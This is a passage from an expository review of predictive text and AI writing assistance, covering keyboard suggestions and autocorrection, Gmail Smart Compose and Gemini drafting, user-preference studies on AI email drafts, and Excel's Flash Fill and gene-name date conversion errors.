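Others use suggestions for help with spelling. Lehmann and colleagues identified eight uses of suggestions, including correcting a word. People unsure of a spelling may also look at the bar, then type the word themselves. Li and Feit would count that as a failed check even though the user got what they wanted. In the eye-tracking data, nine people who typed without autocorrection picked 23% of their words from the bar, compared with 15% among the 18 who had it on. The groups are small, but the difference is consistent with people using the bar to repair mistakes.

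Participants in Quinn and Zhai's experiment preferred designs that required fewer key presses, even though those designs were slower. In the eye-tracking study, people picked 23% of their words from the suggestions when typing with one finger and 13% when typing with two thumbs. Someone holding a bag in the other hand may reasonably accept slower typing in exchange for fewer taps.

Suggestions should save time for people with motor impairments, because each keystroke can take them so long, but the evidence is mixed. Roy and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Koester and Levine in which people with spinal cord injuries, typing with a stick held in the mouth, were slower with suggestions. They also cite later work by Wobbrock and Myers in which suggestions significantly improved a trackball-based writing method for disabled users. In *The Impact of Number of Predictions on User Performance in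 a Dwell Keyboard*, Adhikary, Isom and Vertanen had able-bodied people rest on each key for a full second and found that offering more predictions did not make them faster. That result concerns the number of suggestions, and people who have typed this way for years may behave differently. Speed tests also don't measure fatigue, and a slower method that is less tiring could still be better for these users.

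Second-language writers also have more to gain. In the 2019 typing test, native speakers averaged 37.8 words per minute and people who never normally type in English averaged 25.6. Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) had 156 people write emails with zero, one, three or six suggested phrases at a time. More phrases gave people ideas but made them less efficient, and non-native speakers benefited more from the extra suggestions than native speakers did. The experiment used whole phrases in a text editor, so it is only indirect evidence about single-word suggestions on phones.

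Some users may also wrongly believe that suggestions save them time, perhaps because they notice each saved word but not each wasted glance at the bar. Li and Feit concluded from the eye-tracking data that even daily users' checking habits were poorly suited to the algorithm's performance.

### When the keyboard corrects words unasked

Autocorrection has a better record than word suggestions of speeding up typing, but it can annoy people more. Alharbi and Stuerzlinger (2022) studied its failures and found that autocorrection directly affected users' frustration and how mentally and physically demanding typing felt.

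In the 2020 experiment, 93% of 1,238 autocorrections were right. Repairing a wrong one took 5.5 seconds on average, while people spent 2.7 seconds correcting their own mistakes in a phrase that had any. If a right correction saves those 2.7 seconds, the offer threshold, above which autocorrection saves time overall, is about 67%, and 93% is well above it. Alharbi and colleagues nonetheless found no significant difference in speed between phrases with and without autocorrections. But autocorrections happen mostly where the typist has made a mistake, so typing those phrases as fast as the others may itself be a benefit.

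The average doesn't show the failures that people remember. Many wrong corrections changed the names of people or companies, such as Doyle and Gallup. In 52% of them, the user's original typing was closer to the intended word than the replacement was. Users undid 30% immediately, but left 36% in the finished text because they didn't notice or didn't care. The users were paid volunteers copying other people's sentences, so they had little reason to care. In a real message, the recipient sees a misspelled name and will probably blame the sender.

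## Gmail's sentence completion and email drafting

Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that finishes sentences, shows its suggestions inline, where a writer is often already looking. This avoids the glances at a separate suggestion bar that contribute to slow typing on phone keyboards. Li and Feit's simulated typist sped up after a similar change. Google announced Smart Compose in May 2018, and *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes how it works in more detail than companies usually give.

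### How Smart Compose finishes a sentence

Smart Compose makes a new prediction at almost every keystroke. It uses the text typed so far, the subject line, the email the user is answering, the date and time, and the user's locale (a language and country setting). When the user types "I will work on T", it offers "Thursday" if the earlier email reads "Thursday is great!" and "Tuesday" if that email is about Tuesday. The date helps it suggest "Happy Thanksgiving" at the right time of year, and the locale helps it choose between "behavior" and "behaviour".

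The software first turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts the numbers so that words used in similar ways get similar embeddings. Smart Compose averages the embeddings of the words in the subject line and the earlier email. This loses the word order, so "the bank owes the client" and "the client owes the bank" have the same average, but the calculation is quick and happens only once per message.

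A language model, in this case a recurrent neural network, then processes the words typed so far one at a time and keeps a running summary of them. Smart Compose attaches the averaged context to each word before the model processes it. After the last word, the model assigns each of the 50,000 words in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Google trained it on emails that Gmail users had written. The company had about 8 billion of these emails in English and held back a fifth for testing.

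Smart Compose uses beam search, which tracks several candidate phrases at once, because always choosing the most likely next word can lead to a poor phrase. In each round, it extends every candidate by a few likely next words and keeps only the best results. A candidate is complete when it reaches the end of a sentence or a maximum length. If the user has stopped in the middle of a word, the search starts with only the words that match the letters already typed.

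The candidates compete on a confidence score, which is the logarithm of the phrase's probability, adjusted for its length. The simplest adjustment is to average over the n words:

score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability of the first word given the context and the typed text, p₂ is the probability of the second word given all that and the first word, and so on. Without the division, the score would favor short phrases, because every extra word lowers the total. Gmail shows only the best candidate, and only if its score passes a cut-off.

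This cut-off differs from the offer threshold. Because the score is an average, a five-word phrase in which each word has a probability of 0.8 scores the same as a single word with that probability, yet the whole phrase has only a 33% chance of being right. That may still be high enough to justify offering the phrase. If it takes 1 second to read and saves 6 seconds when it is right, the offer threshold is about 14%. But Google set the cut-off to make suggestions appear at a chosen frequency, and Chen and colleagues don't explain how they picked that frequency.

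### Why the answer had to arrive within 100 milliseconds

Someone typing 60 words a minute presses a key about every 200 milliseconds, so if a suggestion takes 300 milliseconds to arrive, the user has already typed more text. Wu (2018), in *Smart Compose*, gives a target of 100 milliseconds so that users don't notice a delay. Chen and colleagues worked to a stricter limit of under 60 milliseconds for 90% of responses.

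The time limit ruled out some of the better models. Google tried treating the task like translation, with the subject and earlier email as the source text and the new email as the translation. The predictions were good, but Wu reports that it was too slow by orders of magnitude. Averaging the context was much faster and only slightly less accurate. This still took hundreds of milliseconds on average on an ordinary processor, and Google cut this to tens of milliseconds by using its own chips for neural networks. Smart Compose also keeps its earlier calculations between keystrokes, so it usually has to process only the newest words.

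Chen and colleagues compared models on two measures. *Log perplexity* is lower when a model assigns higher probabilities to the words people wrote, so lower is better. *ExactMatch* is the share of suggestions that match, word for word, what the person went on to write. For ExactMatch, they adjusted each model's confidence cut-off so that all the models made suggestions equally often. Otherwise, a model could score well by making suggestions only when its confidence was very high.

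| Model | Log perplexity | ExactMatch, one word | ExactMatch, five words | ExactMatch, all lengths | Relative time per suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller recurrent network | 3.26 | 84.6% | 31.8% | 67.0% | 1 |
| Larger recurrent network | 3.13 | 84.9% | 36.2% | 68.3% | 2.2 |
| Large Transformer | 2.90 | 85.3% | 43.9% | 67.7% | 4.0 |

The Transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, uses all the earlier words at each step. It was clearly better at predicting five-word phrases, but most suggestions were short, so its overall ExactMatch was no better than the larger recurrent network's. It also took four times as long as the smaller recurrent network, and Google kept the recurrent design. Chen and colleagues suspect that the Transformer's advantage lay mostly in cases where the model was unsure, when Smart Compose would not have shown a suggestion.

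Including the subject and earlier email helped the smaller network somewhat, lowering its log perplexity from 3.39 to 3.26. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, this is like narrowing the choice of next word from about 30 equally likely options to 26.

Google also built a small personal model for each user, based on which words follow which in the email that person sent over the past few months. Smart Compose blends the two predictions:

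P = αP(personal) + (1 − α)P(global)

Blending the global and personal models worked best with a blending weight (α) of 0.4. On one test account, the global model completed "Will this work for sm" with "small group", while the blended model suggested "smartcompose". Users' clicks on suggestions rose by about 6% in relative terms after personal models launched, so an acceptance rate of 10% would have become 10.6%. Chen and colleagues don't report the actual rate.

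None of these figures shows that Smart Compose saves time. ExactMatch compares suggestions with emails already written, so a phrase the user would have accepted can still count as wrong. Chen and colleagues report that the feature saves over a billion characters of typing a week. Gmail had more than 1.5 billion users, so this is less than one character per user per week, although many of them presumably never used the feature. As the keyboard studies found, people can save keystrokes and still take longer.

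### Private text and gendered pronouns

A model trained on private email could in principle complete one user's sentence with another person's phone number. To reduce that risk, Google replaced phone numbers, personal names, email addresses and rare words with placeholders before training. Chen and colleagues then tested whether the model had memorized anything other than common phrases used by several people.

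Google's engineers drew on *The Secret Sharer* (2018), in which Carlini and colleagues planted invented secrets in a model's training text and measured whether the model assigned them a higher probability than similar strings that were not in the text. The engineers say their testing was extensive but give no results, so outsiders can't judge how well the protection worked. They were not allowed to read the emails, which helped protect users' privacy but also meant that nobody could look through the training data for problems.

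Google found gender bias in Gmail's sentence completion by trying out sentences. After "I am meeting an investor next week", the model suggested asking whether the reader wanted to meet "him". When the sentence mentioned a nurse, it suggested "her". In response, Google removed every suggestion that contained a gendered pronoun.

This also blocks correct suggestions, for example when the writer has already called the investor "she". The tradeoff is still reasonable, because typing a pronoun takes about a second, while a wrong one that the writer misses may offend the recipient. But the block doesn't remove the model's association between nurses and women, which could still affect the choice of other words. Chen and colleagues present the block as a way to limit the harm while they look for better methods.

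### From short replies to whole drafts

Gmail had Smart Reply before Smart Compose. Smart Reply offers short answers to an incoming message, which it originally chose from a fairly small list that people had approved in advance. In one sense, it takes over more of the writing than Smart Compose does, because it proposes what the message says, whereas Smart Compose usually helps with a sentence the user has already begun.

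Newer features use Gemini, Google's family of large language models, and write much more. "Help me write" drafts an email from an instruction, such as a request for a thank-you note after an interview. Users can then make the draft more formal, longer or shorter, and can do the same to emails they wrote themselves. 9to5Google's *Gmail making Help Me Write, AI summaries, & Suggested Replies free* (2026) reports that Google made the feature free for personal accounts in January 2026.

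Suggested Replies succeeded Smart Reply at the same time. It uses the conversation so far and imitates the user's style. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* gives the example of an aunt who asks whether to bring cake instead of pie to a family gathering. Gmail drafts an answer, which the user can edit before sending. Gmail may have no information about whether the family wants cake, so users have to check the answer's content as well as its tone.

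In May, more paying customers got a newer version of "Help me write" that learns their style from sent mail and can use information from their Google Drive files (Android Authority, 2026). On 10 November, Google began extending the version without personalization to all adult users of Workspace, its software for businesses and schools (Google, 2026). The table shows who has which writing features as of late 2026.

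| Feature | What it does | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Compose | Finishes the sentence in progress | Users with Gmail's smart features switched on |
| Suggested Replies | Offers replies based on the conversation | Paying personal subscribers and some Workspace plans worldwide, and free personal accounts in the US (English only) |
| "Help me write" | Drafts or revises an email on request | Adults with a Workspace or personal account and smart features switched on |
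| "Help me write", personalized | Also uses the user's style and Drive files | Some Workspace plans and paying personal subscribers |
| Proofread | Suggests changes to wording, tone and style | Paying personal subscribers and some Workspace plans (English only) |

The rows for Suggested Replies and Proofread are based on the May version of Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail*. According to that page, "Help me write" was also available on free personal accounts only in the US. The November announcement doesn't include this limit, so Google has either lifted it or left it out of the announcement.

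Gmail now also shows summaries at the top of long email threads, and the November expansion includes them. Mehta (2026) reports in *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* that Workspace users in the US were getting Gmail Live, which answers spoken questions about the inbox.

Gmail may soon offer to draft an email before the user has typed anything. Gangwar (2026), in *Google could make it easier to use Gmail's 'Help Me Write' feature*, found signs of a box labelled "Describe your message" that would appear by default in new emails. Google had not released it as of October. Users could presumably ignore the box and write the email themselves, but the first option they saw would be to give Gmail an instruction.

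### What changes with more and longer suggestions

Google appears not to have published anything about the Gemini features as detailed as the Smart Compose paper. ExactMatch would be of little use for evaluating them, since a drafted email will almost never match what the user would have written word for word. The better evidence on help with longer passages comes from experiments outside Google.

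In the email experiment by Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, having more phrases to choose from gave people ideas but made them less efficient. Each added phrase takes as long to read as the first but is less likely to be the one the user wants. As an invented example, suppose each phrase takes half a second to read and a useful one saves 3 seconds of typing. A single phrase that is useful 30% of the time saves 0.4 seconds on average. Six phrases take 3 seconds to read, so even if one of them is useful 60% of the time, the user loses 1.2 seconds on average.

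However, a writer who is stuck may gladly spend those 3 seconds. The extra phrases helped non-native speakers more, perhaps because recognizing a natural phrase in a foreign language is often easier than coming up with one. Smart Compose shows only its top candidate, which suits people who know what they want to say and how to say it.

In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024) tested how the length of suggestions affects writing. They had 131 people respond to argumentative writing prompts with no help, with next-sentence suggestions, and with next-paragraph suggestions. Sentence suggestions didn't significantly improve writing quality or speed. Paragraph suggestions improved both, especially for people who don't write regularly or are less comfortable with technology.

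Satisfaction and ownership fell moderately with AI help, though, and the researchers found no significant increase in mental effort that would explain it. A likelier reason is that people wrote less of the text themselves, and so made fewer of the decisions about which point came next and how to support it. The results may not fully apply to email, because ownership probably matters less in a note about a meeting room than in an argument the writer is supposed to believe.

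Both experiments used old models. Buschek and colleagues used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and Dhillon and colleagues used a model from 2023 at the latest. Nobody appears to have repeated either comparison with a current model. Newer models write better, so the gains in quality may now be larger, and sentence suggestions may help where they didn't before. But if people lose their sense of ownership because they write less, better text won't necessarily restore it. Neither comparison shows whether suggestions also change writers' opinions, which other experiments have tested directly.

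### Defaults, bundled settings and the lawsuit

Google tells Workspace administrators that these smart features are off by default for organizations based in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Japan, and on by default everywhere else. Administrators can change the default for their organization, and individual users can override it.

Switching the features off has side effects, because Google groups them with other services. Turning off the setting for Gmail, Chat and Meet removes Smart Compose and Smart Reply, but also the sorting of email into tabs such as Social and Promotions, and the summary cards that track parcels and trips. Turning off a separate setting for Workspace as a whole removes Gemini's drafts and summaries, along with personalized search in Drive and the flights and invitations that Calendar picks up from Gmail. TechSpot reports that the first setting also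 controls spell check and spam filters, but Google's list of affected features includes neither.

Google grouped these features before it introduced Gemini. *New settings for smart features and personalization in Gmail* (Google, 2020) presented the original switch as a way to give users more control over their data, but the switch gives less control to someone who wants parcel tracking without the AI. Ellis (2026), in *How to turn off Gemini in Gmail*, found no single switch for Gemini in Gmail. Hawkins (2026), in *Gmail's AI Summaries Highlight A Growing Problem With Google's Gemini Expansion*, complained that people who want Gemini in Docs and Sheets must also accept it in Gmail. Workplace administrators can disable Gemini in Gmail.

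People may therefore leave the settings on just to get their flights in the calendar, so a high share of users with Gemini enabled would be weak evidence that they like it. The default also matters differently for each feature, because thread summaries appear automatically, while "Help me write" produces nothing until the user asks for a draft. For users who never ask, the main concern is what Google's software may read.

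That concern led to a public dispute in November 2025. The blogger Dave Jones warned that Gmail had automatically opted users in to AI training on their messages and attachments. Google denied this, TechSpot reports. The same month, two users filed a proposed class action, *Thele v. Google*, in federal court in California. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the plaintiffs accuse Google of using Gemini to "access and exploit" users' entire email history unless users find the setting and turn it off. The plaintiffs say this violates a 1967 California law against secretly recording confidential communications. They also say Google used to ask people to opt in to Gemini but later turned it on by default for Gmail, Chat and Meet.

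Google asked the court to dismiss the case in January 2026, according to Law360's *Thele v. Google LLC*, arguing that the users hadn't claimed that anyone had accessed their data or that they had suffered harm. Judge Noel Wise agreed on 7 July. Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) reports that the judge faulted the users for describing what Gemini could do with people's data without alleging that it had affected their own. Wen, a lawyer who summarized the decision, notes that the court also counted the off switch against the users, reasoning that they could "eliminate any risk of future harm by disabling the feature". The court did not decide whether turning Gemini on by default was lawful.

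The judge gave the users 21 days to file a revised complaint. MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported on 18 August that they had filed one, again accusing Google of turning Gemini on by default while presenting it as a choice. The court does not appear to have ruled on the revised complaint by early December 2026.

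## Which emails people want AI to draft

Gmail can now draft some replies before the user asks, which requires predicting which emails the user would want help with. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) tested which factors should guide that prediction. Participants mostly wanted drafts for emails that would take a lot of work to write, and urgency made no measurable difference. Yet they later ranked urgency as the most important factor.

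### Choosing between pairs of emails

The 50 participants all handled email regularly at work. They played a project manager at a large technology company and read short descriptions of incoming requests. Each request was urgent or not, took a lot or a little effort to answer, came from an important or a less important sender, and was routine or novel. Lai and colleagues had GPT-5 write one scenario for each of the 16 combinations. In one, a director needs the percentages on a slide updated for a call in an hour. In another, a director wants the usual in-depth quarterly summary for a meeting next week.

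Each participant saw 15 pairs of emails, drawn at random from the 120 possible, and chose the email in each pair they would rather have AI help draft. They explained each choice in writing and, at the end, ranked the four factors by importance.

Lai and colleagues turned the 750 choices into a single ranking with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each email i a strength s_i, which is a positive number, and the probability that people choose email i over email j is

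P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

If the quarterly summary has a strength of 6, the slide 2, and a yes-or-no question 1, people would choose the summary over the slide 6 / (6 + 2) = 75% of the time, and the slide over the question 67% of the time. In practice, a computer works backward from the observed choices to find the strengths that make them most probable. This also uses indirect evidence, which helps because each pair came up only about six times.

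Strengths of 60, 20 and 10 would give the same probabilities. The model can therefore rank emails, but it can't show how many of them people would want drafted at all. Participants could not reject both emails, so someone who would rather write all 16 replies alone still had to pick 15 drafts. Software that compares p with an offer threshold needs the probability that the user wants this particular draft, which these data don't provide.

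### Effort and urgency

Effort had a correlation of 0.597 with the emails' strengths. On average, high-effort emails ranked 5.5 places above low-effort ones in the list of 16. Emails from important senders ranked an average of 2.25 places above the others, and routine emails ranked 2.25 places above novel ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. Urgent and non-urgent emails had the same average rank.

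A correlation of zero across only 16 scenarios is weak evidence that urgency doesn't matter. If these scenarios are a sample of work emails in general, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. Urgency may also make some people want a draft because time is short, and others not want one because they have no time to check it.

The result about effort is better supported but less surprising. Several of the low-effort emails asked for a yes or no, or for a file to be sent again, which left almost nothing to draft. The high-effort emails asked for documents such as an impact analysis or a plan for new compliance rules. The experiment therefore compared long documents with very short replies, so it can't show how much effort matters among ordinary emails of a few paragraphs.

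Lai and colleagues also report that high-effort emails had 13.68 times higher odds of being selected. That ratio can't describe individual choices. If it did, picking the high-effort email, and guessing when both emails took equal effort, would be right about 73% of the time, but none of their prediction methods did better than 61.3%.

The reasons participants wrote partly support the effort result. A language model sorted these reasons into themes. Participants mentioned that the email was complex to draft in 14.7% of them, and that a task was too simple to need AI in 12.8%. In another 10.1%, they mentioned a template or an earlier version that the AI could follow. One participant wrote, "format already existing so human validation will be faster". Lai and colleagues suggest that designers should make drafts easy to check, not only more accurate. This makes sense because a bad draft does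 less harm if people can check it quickly, but participants mentioned ease of checking itself in only 1.3% of the reasons, about ten comments.

Urgency was the most common theme in the reasons people gave, at 20.3%. Lai and colleagues call this a puzzle because urgency didn't predict people's choices. Urgency may have made some people want an AI draft and others avoid one, so that the effects canceled out. Or people may have cited a deadline to justify a choice they had made for another reason.

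### How far participants misjudged themselves

Effort came a close second out of four in the final ranking, averaging 2.18 to urgency's 2.06, where 1 was the most important. Lai and colleagues nevertheless describe a "complete preference inversion".

Even urgency's small lead over effort depends on a few people. Participants who were uncomfortable with AI all ranked urgency first and gave effort an average rank of 3.25, an average that requires at least four people. Leaving out four such people puts effort ahead among the rest, with an average rank of 2.09 against 2.15 for urgency.

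The survey may also have favoured urgency. It listed urgency first, then effort, sender and type, and the participants' overall ranking followed the same order. The question was how important each factor was "in terms of an email worth drafting", with no mention of AI. Participants could reasonably have taken this to mean which emails deserve a reply, and urgency is a good reason to reply.

Lai and colleagues also report that 66% of participants mentioned urgency when they looked back on their choices, while urgency appeared in 20.3% of the reasons given at the time. But the survey form asked participants for a list ("factor1, factor2, factor3"), and they named almost three factors each, whereas the earlier reasons usually contained one. As a share of all themes mentioned, urgency rose only from about 20% to 23%.

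### Three rules for predicting a choice

Lai and colleagues compared three simple rules to estimate how much accuracy would be lost by trusting people's rankings. Each rule gives an email points for the factors that apply to it and predicts that people will choose the email with more points.

| Rule | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Type | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' ranking | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
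| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| Participants' choices | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

The urgent slide and the quarterly summary are both routine requests from a director. The rule based on the ranking gives the slide 40 points for urgency and the summary 30 for effort, so it selects the slide. The rule based on choices gives the slide 0 points and the summary 55, so it selects the summary.

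The best and worst rules differ by 3.6 percentage points, or about 27 choices out of 750. Lai and colleagues found this difference statistically significant, but they treated the choices as independent even though each person made 15. The ranking rule trails equal weights by only about nine choices, and that gap may depend on how the researchers broke ties, because equal weights produce a tie in 27 of the 120 possible pairs.

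The third rule also had an advantage, because its weights came from the same choices it was apparently scored on. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since a machine-learning model tested on choices left out of its training reached 60.5%, again significantly better than the ranking rule. Giving urgency the most weight seems to have been a mistake for these 16 emails. Even the best rule got almost four in ten choices wrong, which Lai and colleagues attribute partly to reducing each email to four yes-or-no factors.

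### Learning from choices or from instructions

Lai and colleagues conclude that software should learn from what users do, such as which suggestions they accept, because settings pages rely on people knowing what drives their decisions. They also recommend showing users the patterns the software finds, since learning in secret could damage trust. Seven of the eight researchers work at Microsoft, which already has data on how people use its email software and would benefit if such data were the best guide to what users want.

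Economists distinguish *stated* preferences, which people report, from *revealed* preferences, which their choices imply. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), a study of AI models, counts a preference as revealed only if the chooser has to carry out the choice. By that standard, Lai and colleagues collected only stated preferences, because their participants received no drafts and sent no emails. The contrast is therefore between a general ranking and a series of specific hypothetical choices.

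Specific statements of preference may be more informative than general ones. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used data from 1,396 people who said how much they cared about qualities such as creativity and factual accuracy, then rated chatbot answers. These general priorities did not predict how much weight people gave to an answer's length, but their requests did. People who had asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, gave length less weight in their ratings. An email user's instruction not to draft yes-or-no replies may likewise be more useful than a ranking of four factors.

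An experiment with money at stake provides better evidence for learning from choices. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 US adults chose between pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them. An AI that saw a person's past choices matched 74% of that person's later ones, compared with 71% for an AI that saw only the instructions. Just two past choices worked as well as the instructions. But AI-written instructions worked about as well as the full set of choices, so the difficulty was mostly in finding the right words. For about a quarter of participants, their own instructions worked better than their choices.

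People's choices can also be a misleading guide to which tasks they want automated. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), people did small tasks, such as writing a short thank-you message or adding two numbers, with a chatbot available on the page. They used it for 38% of the easy tasks, although a separate group had said they would prefer AI for only 20%. When the researchers randomly assigned people to use AI or work alone, easy tasks took 70 seconds with AI and 60 without. However, AI reduced the effort people reported across the whole set of tasks, so some may have been willing to lose a little time.

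Yu and colleagues also found that using AI made people more likely to choose it again. People who had done two tasks with AI, as instructed, chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% for people who had done the first two alone. Software that learned from these choices would treat a habit it had helped to create as a preference.

Accuracy in predicting choices is also the wrong test for some instructions. A user who asks the software never to draft messages to family may still accept such a draft when tired, and that temptation may be the reason for the instruction. It seems better to treat explicit refusals as limits and to use past behaviour only to decide which other emails to offer to draft.

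### What people use AI to write

Studies of real use provide little evidence about which emails people have AI draft. In a 2025 AP-NORC poll reported by Florida Politics, about a third of US adults said they use AI to help write emails. One of them, an audiologist, drafts professional emails with it but avoids it for important information such as medical advice.

Data from Microsoft's Copilot cover many office workers but don't distinguish between kinds of email. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) found that users spent 18% less time reading email and replied almost 10% faster. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) found that the number of emails people replied to hardly changed. The biggest effect may therefore have been on reading, perhaps because Copilot summarizes long threads.

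*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that writing was the most common work-related use. According to Harvard's D3 Institute, writing made up 40% of work messages, and about two-thirds of those asked ChatGPT to edit, critique or summarize text the user supplied. Lai and colleagues asked only about drafting, but these figures, which cover all kinds of writing, suggest that some people who would turn down an AI draft would still like help with their own.

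### How recipients judge the sender

Recipients also have a stake in who writes an email, which senders' choices and instructions don't take into account. Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman surveyed 1,100 professionals about AI-assisted messages at work and found that AI could make managers' emails seem more professional but the managers less trustworthy, according to the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*.

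The survey used a congratulatory message. CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, reports that 83% of employees thought supervisors who had used little AI were sincere, compared with 40% to 52% for those who had used a lot. According to Digital Watch's *Employees trust managers less when emails use AI*, employees judged their own use of AI more kindly than their supervisors' and were more forgiving of AI in factual emails. That greater tolerance for factual emails fits the WORKBank survey, in which compliance officers were happy to let AI handle their letters about licensing decisions.

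Recipients often don't know whether AI wrote a message. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) describes an experiment in which people imagined receiving an email and got different information about whether AI had written it. The researchers concluded that people form overly positive impressions of senders by default, even though AI use is now widespread. Recipients may therefore think no less of a sender who uses AI until they find out.

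Apologies are harder to delegate to AI because recipients use them to judge whether the sender is sorry. In an experiment with hypothetical messages that apologized or laid blame, *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) found that people considered messages labelled as AI-assisted less informative about the sender's moral character.

Lai and colleagues found that only 4.8% of the reasons they collected mentioned avoiding AI for risky or sensitive emails, and they infer that such worries don't dominate people's decisions. But all 16 scenarios were work requests to a project manager, with no apologies, condolences or congratulations, and the researchers acknowledge leaving out emotional tone. A three-sentence apology can take an hour to write, so software that offered drafts wherever it detected effort would offer one for the apology too, even if the writer didn't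 want one.

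## Filling and automatic conversion in Excel

Few people care who types a column of surnames, so the objections to an AI-written apology hardly apply to a spreadsheet. Users mainly need the entries to be right, and they are more likely to catch a wrong one if Microsoft Excel suggests it before entering it. Some Excel features do this, but others put their results straight into the sheet.

| Feature | What goes into the cell | Does the user see it first? | Can it change later? |
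|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Fill | Text that follows the pattern of the user's examples | Yes | No |
| Copilot formula suggestions | A formula | Yes, with its result | Yes, when the data change |
| Automatic conversion | A date or number in place of what the user typed | No | No |
| COPILOT function (withdrawn in September 2026) | An AI model's answer | No | Yes, even when the data stay the same |

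### Flash Fill

Flash Fill, introduced in Excel 2013, splits, joins and reformats text. When a user types the first one or two surnames from a column of full names into the next column, Excel previews the rest in that column. Pressing Enter accepts them all.

The method comes from Sumit Gulwani of Microsoft Research, who wanted software to do the work of the experts on Excel help forums. In *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, Gulwani (2011) describes how people on these forums explained what they wanted, mostly by giving examples of the text they had and the text they needed. An expert would reply with a small program, the user would find a row where it failed, and the exchange could go on for days.

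The software searches for a rule that turns the original text into what the user typed. A rule can copy part of the original, add fixed text such as a comma, repeat a step, or use different methods for different kinds of entry. It locates the part to copy by patterns, such as "the last word" or "from the first digit to the end". The search has three steps:

1. For each example, find all the rules that produce the right result. There can be a huge number of them, so the software stores the pieces they share only once.
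2. Keep the rules that fit every example. If no single rule does, sort the examples into as few groups as possible, find a rule for each group, and look for something in the text, such as a comma, that tells the groups apart.
3. Rank the remaining rules by simplicity and apply the best one to the other rows.

The ranking favours copying over fixed text. Without that preference, "always write Yahav" would explain a single example perfectly well.

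The next table adapts one of Gulwani's examples. The user wants each surname followed by an initial, and types "Yahav, E." beside the first entry in the table.

| Original | Wanted | Rule using the last word | Rule using the second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eran Yahav | Yahav, E. | Yahav, E. | Yahav, E. |
| George Ciprian Necula | Necula, G. | Necula, G. | Ciprian, G. |
| Bill Gates, Sr. | Gates, B. | Sr, B. | Gates, B. |

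Both rules fit the example, but each gets another row wrong. If the user corrects the last row to "Gates, B.", the last-word rule no longer fits, but the second-word rule fits both examples and still produces "Ciprian, G.". Once the user corrects that row too, the software needs a condition. Gulwani's solution takes the word before the comma if there is one, and the last word otherwise.

Gulwani's prototype, an Excel add-in called QuickCode, helped users find such rows. It ran all the remaining rules on every row and highlighted the cells where their results differed. The user could then pick another result or type a new one. QuickCode could also catch some of the user's mistakes. When someone typed "Kimberley, J." beside the name Kimberly Jones, the software found a rule that fit the other examples and suggested "Kimberly, J." instead.

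On more than 100 problems from help forums and the Excel team, the search took less than a tenth of a second on average. No problem needed more than four rounds of examples, and one round was usually enough if the user gave an example of each format at the start. Gulwani reports no failures on problems that the rules could express. The rules couldn't express several others, mostly because those required knowing what the text meant. For instance, the software can't work out the day of the week from a date, and it can't tell that Mao is the surname in "Mao Zedong" because the name has the same format as "Eran Yahav", where the surname comes last.

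A rule can also give the right results for the wrong reason. One of Gulwani's colleagues wanted to count visits to web pages in a "pictures" folder and gave the software a few examples. The results were correct, but the rule relied on the number of slashes in each address. All the picture pages had six, and none of the others did. If someone had later added a page with six slashes to another folder, the rule would have counted it too. A preview wouldn't reveal this, because it shows only the results.

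*CLX* (2018) describes a small study in which nine people used Flash Fill and then predicted what it would do with new entries. The researchers concluded that users didn't understand the rule well enough to know how it would behave. They had an interest in this result because they were comparing Flash Fill with their own tool, which shows users a simple rule, but the result fits the slashes example.

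Excel now has features that let the user read the rule. Formula by Example also works from a few typed values, but it proposes a formula for the rest of the column, so the results update when the data change. With formula completion, the user types "=" and Microsoft's Copilot assistant uses the headers and nearby cells to suggest a whole formula, with a preview of the result and a short description (Solodkin, 2025, *Introducing formula completion*). Solodkin promised a way to turn the suggestions off for the current session. Microsoft's *Turn Copilot formula suggestions on or off in Excel* now describes a more useful switch, which keeps them off until the user turns them back on.

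People don't always check formulas, even when they can read them. In the *TableTalk* (2025) user study, people built spreadsheets with two AI tools and did very little testing, although evaluators later found errors in both tools' formulas.

### How a gene becomes a date

Excel converts entries to dates without showing a preview. If someone types SEPT2, the name of a human gene, Excel reads it as 2 September and displays "2-Sep". It stores the date as a number of days counted from the start of 1900 (46267 for 2 September 2026) and doesn't keep the text the user typed. MARCH1, another gene, becomes 1 March. Excel also reads an E between digits as scientific notation, so the laboratory code 2310009E13 becomes 2.31E+19.

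In 2004, researchers first described how Excel converts gene names into dates and numbers. To find out how common these errors were, Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta used scripts to search 35,175 Excel files that accompanied papers published in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015 (*Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, 2016). The scripts treated a column as a gene list if its first 20 rows contained at least five gene names, then searched the whole column for dates and converted numbers. The researchers opened every suspect file to confirm the errors.

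They found 3,597 papers with Excel gene lists attached, and 704 of these papers (19.6%) had errors in their lists. The affected files contained 23,861 converted names, about 24 per file. Errors were more common in files that researchers had deposited in a public database of gene activity, where 39.7% of the files with gene lists had at least one.

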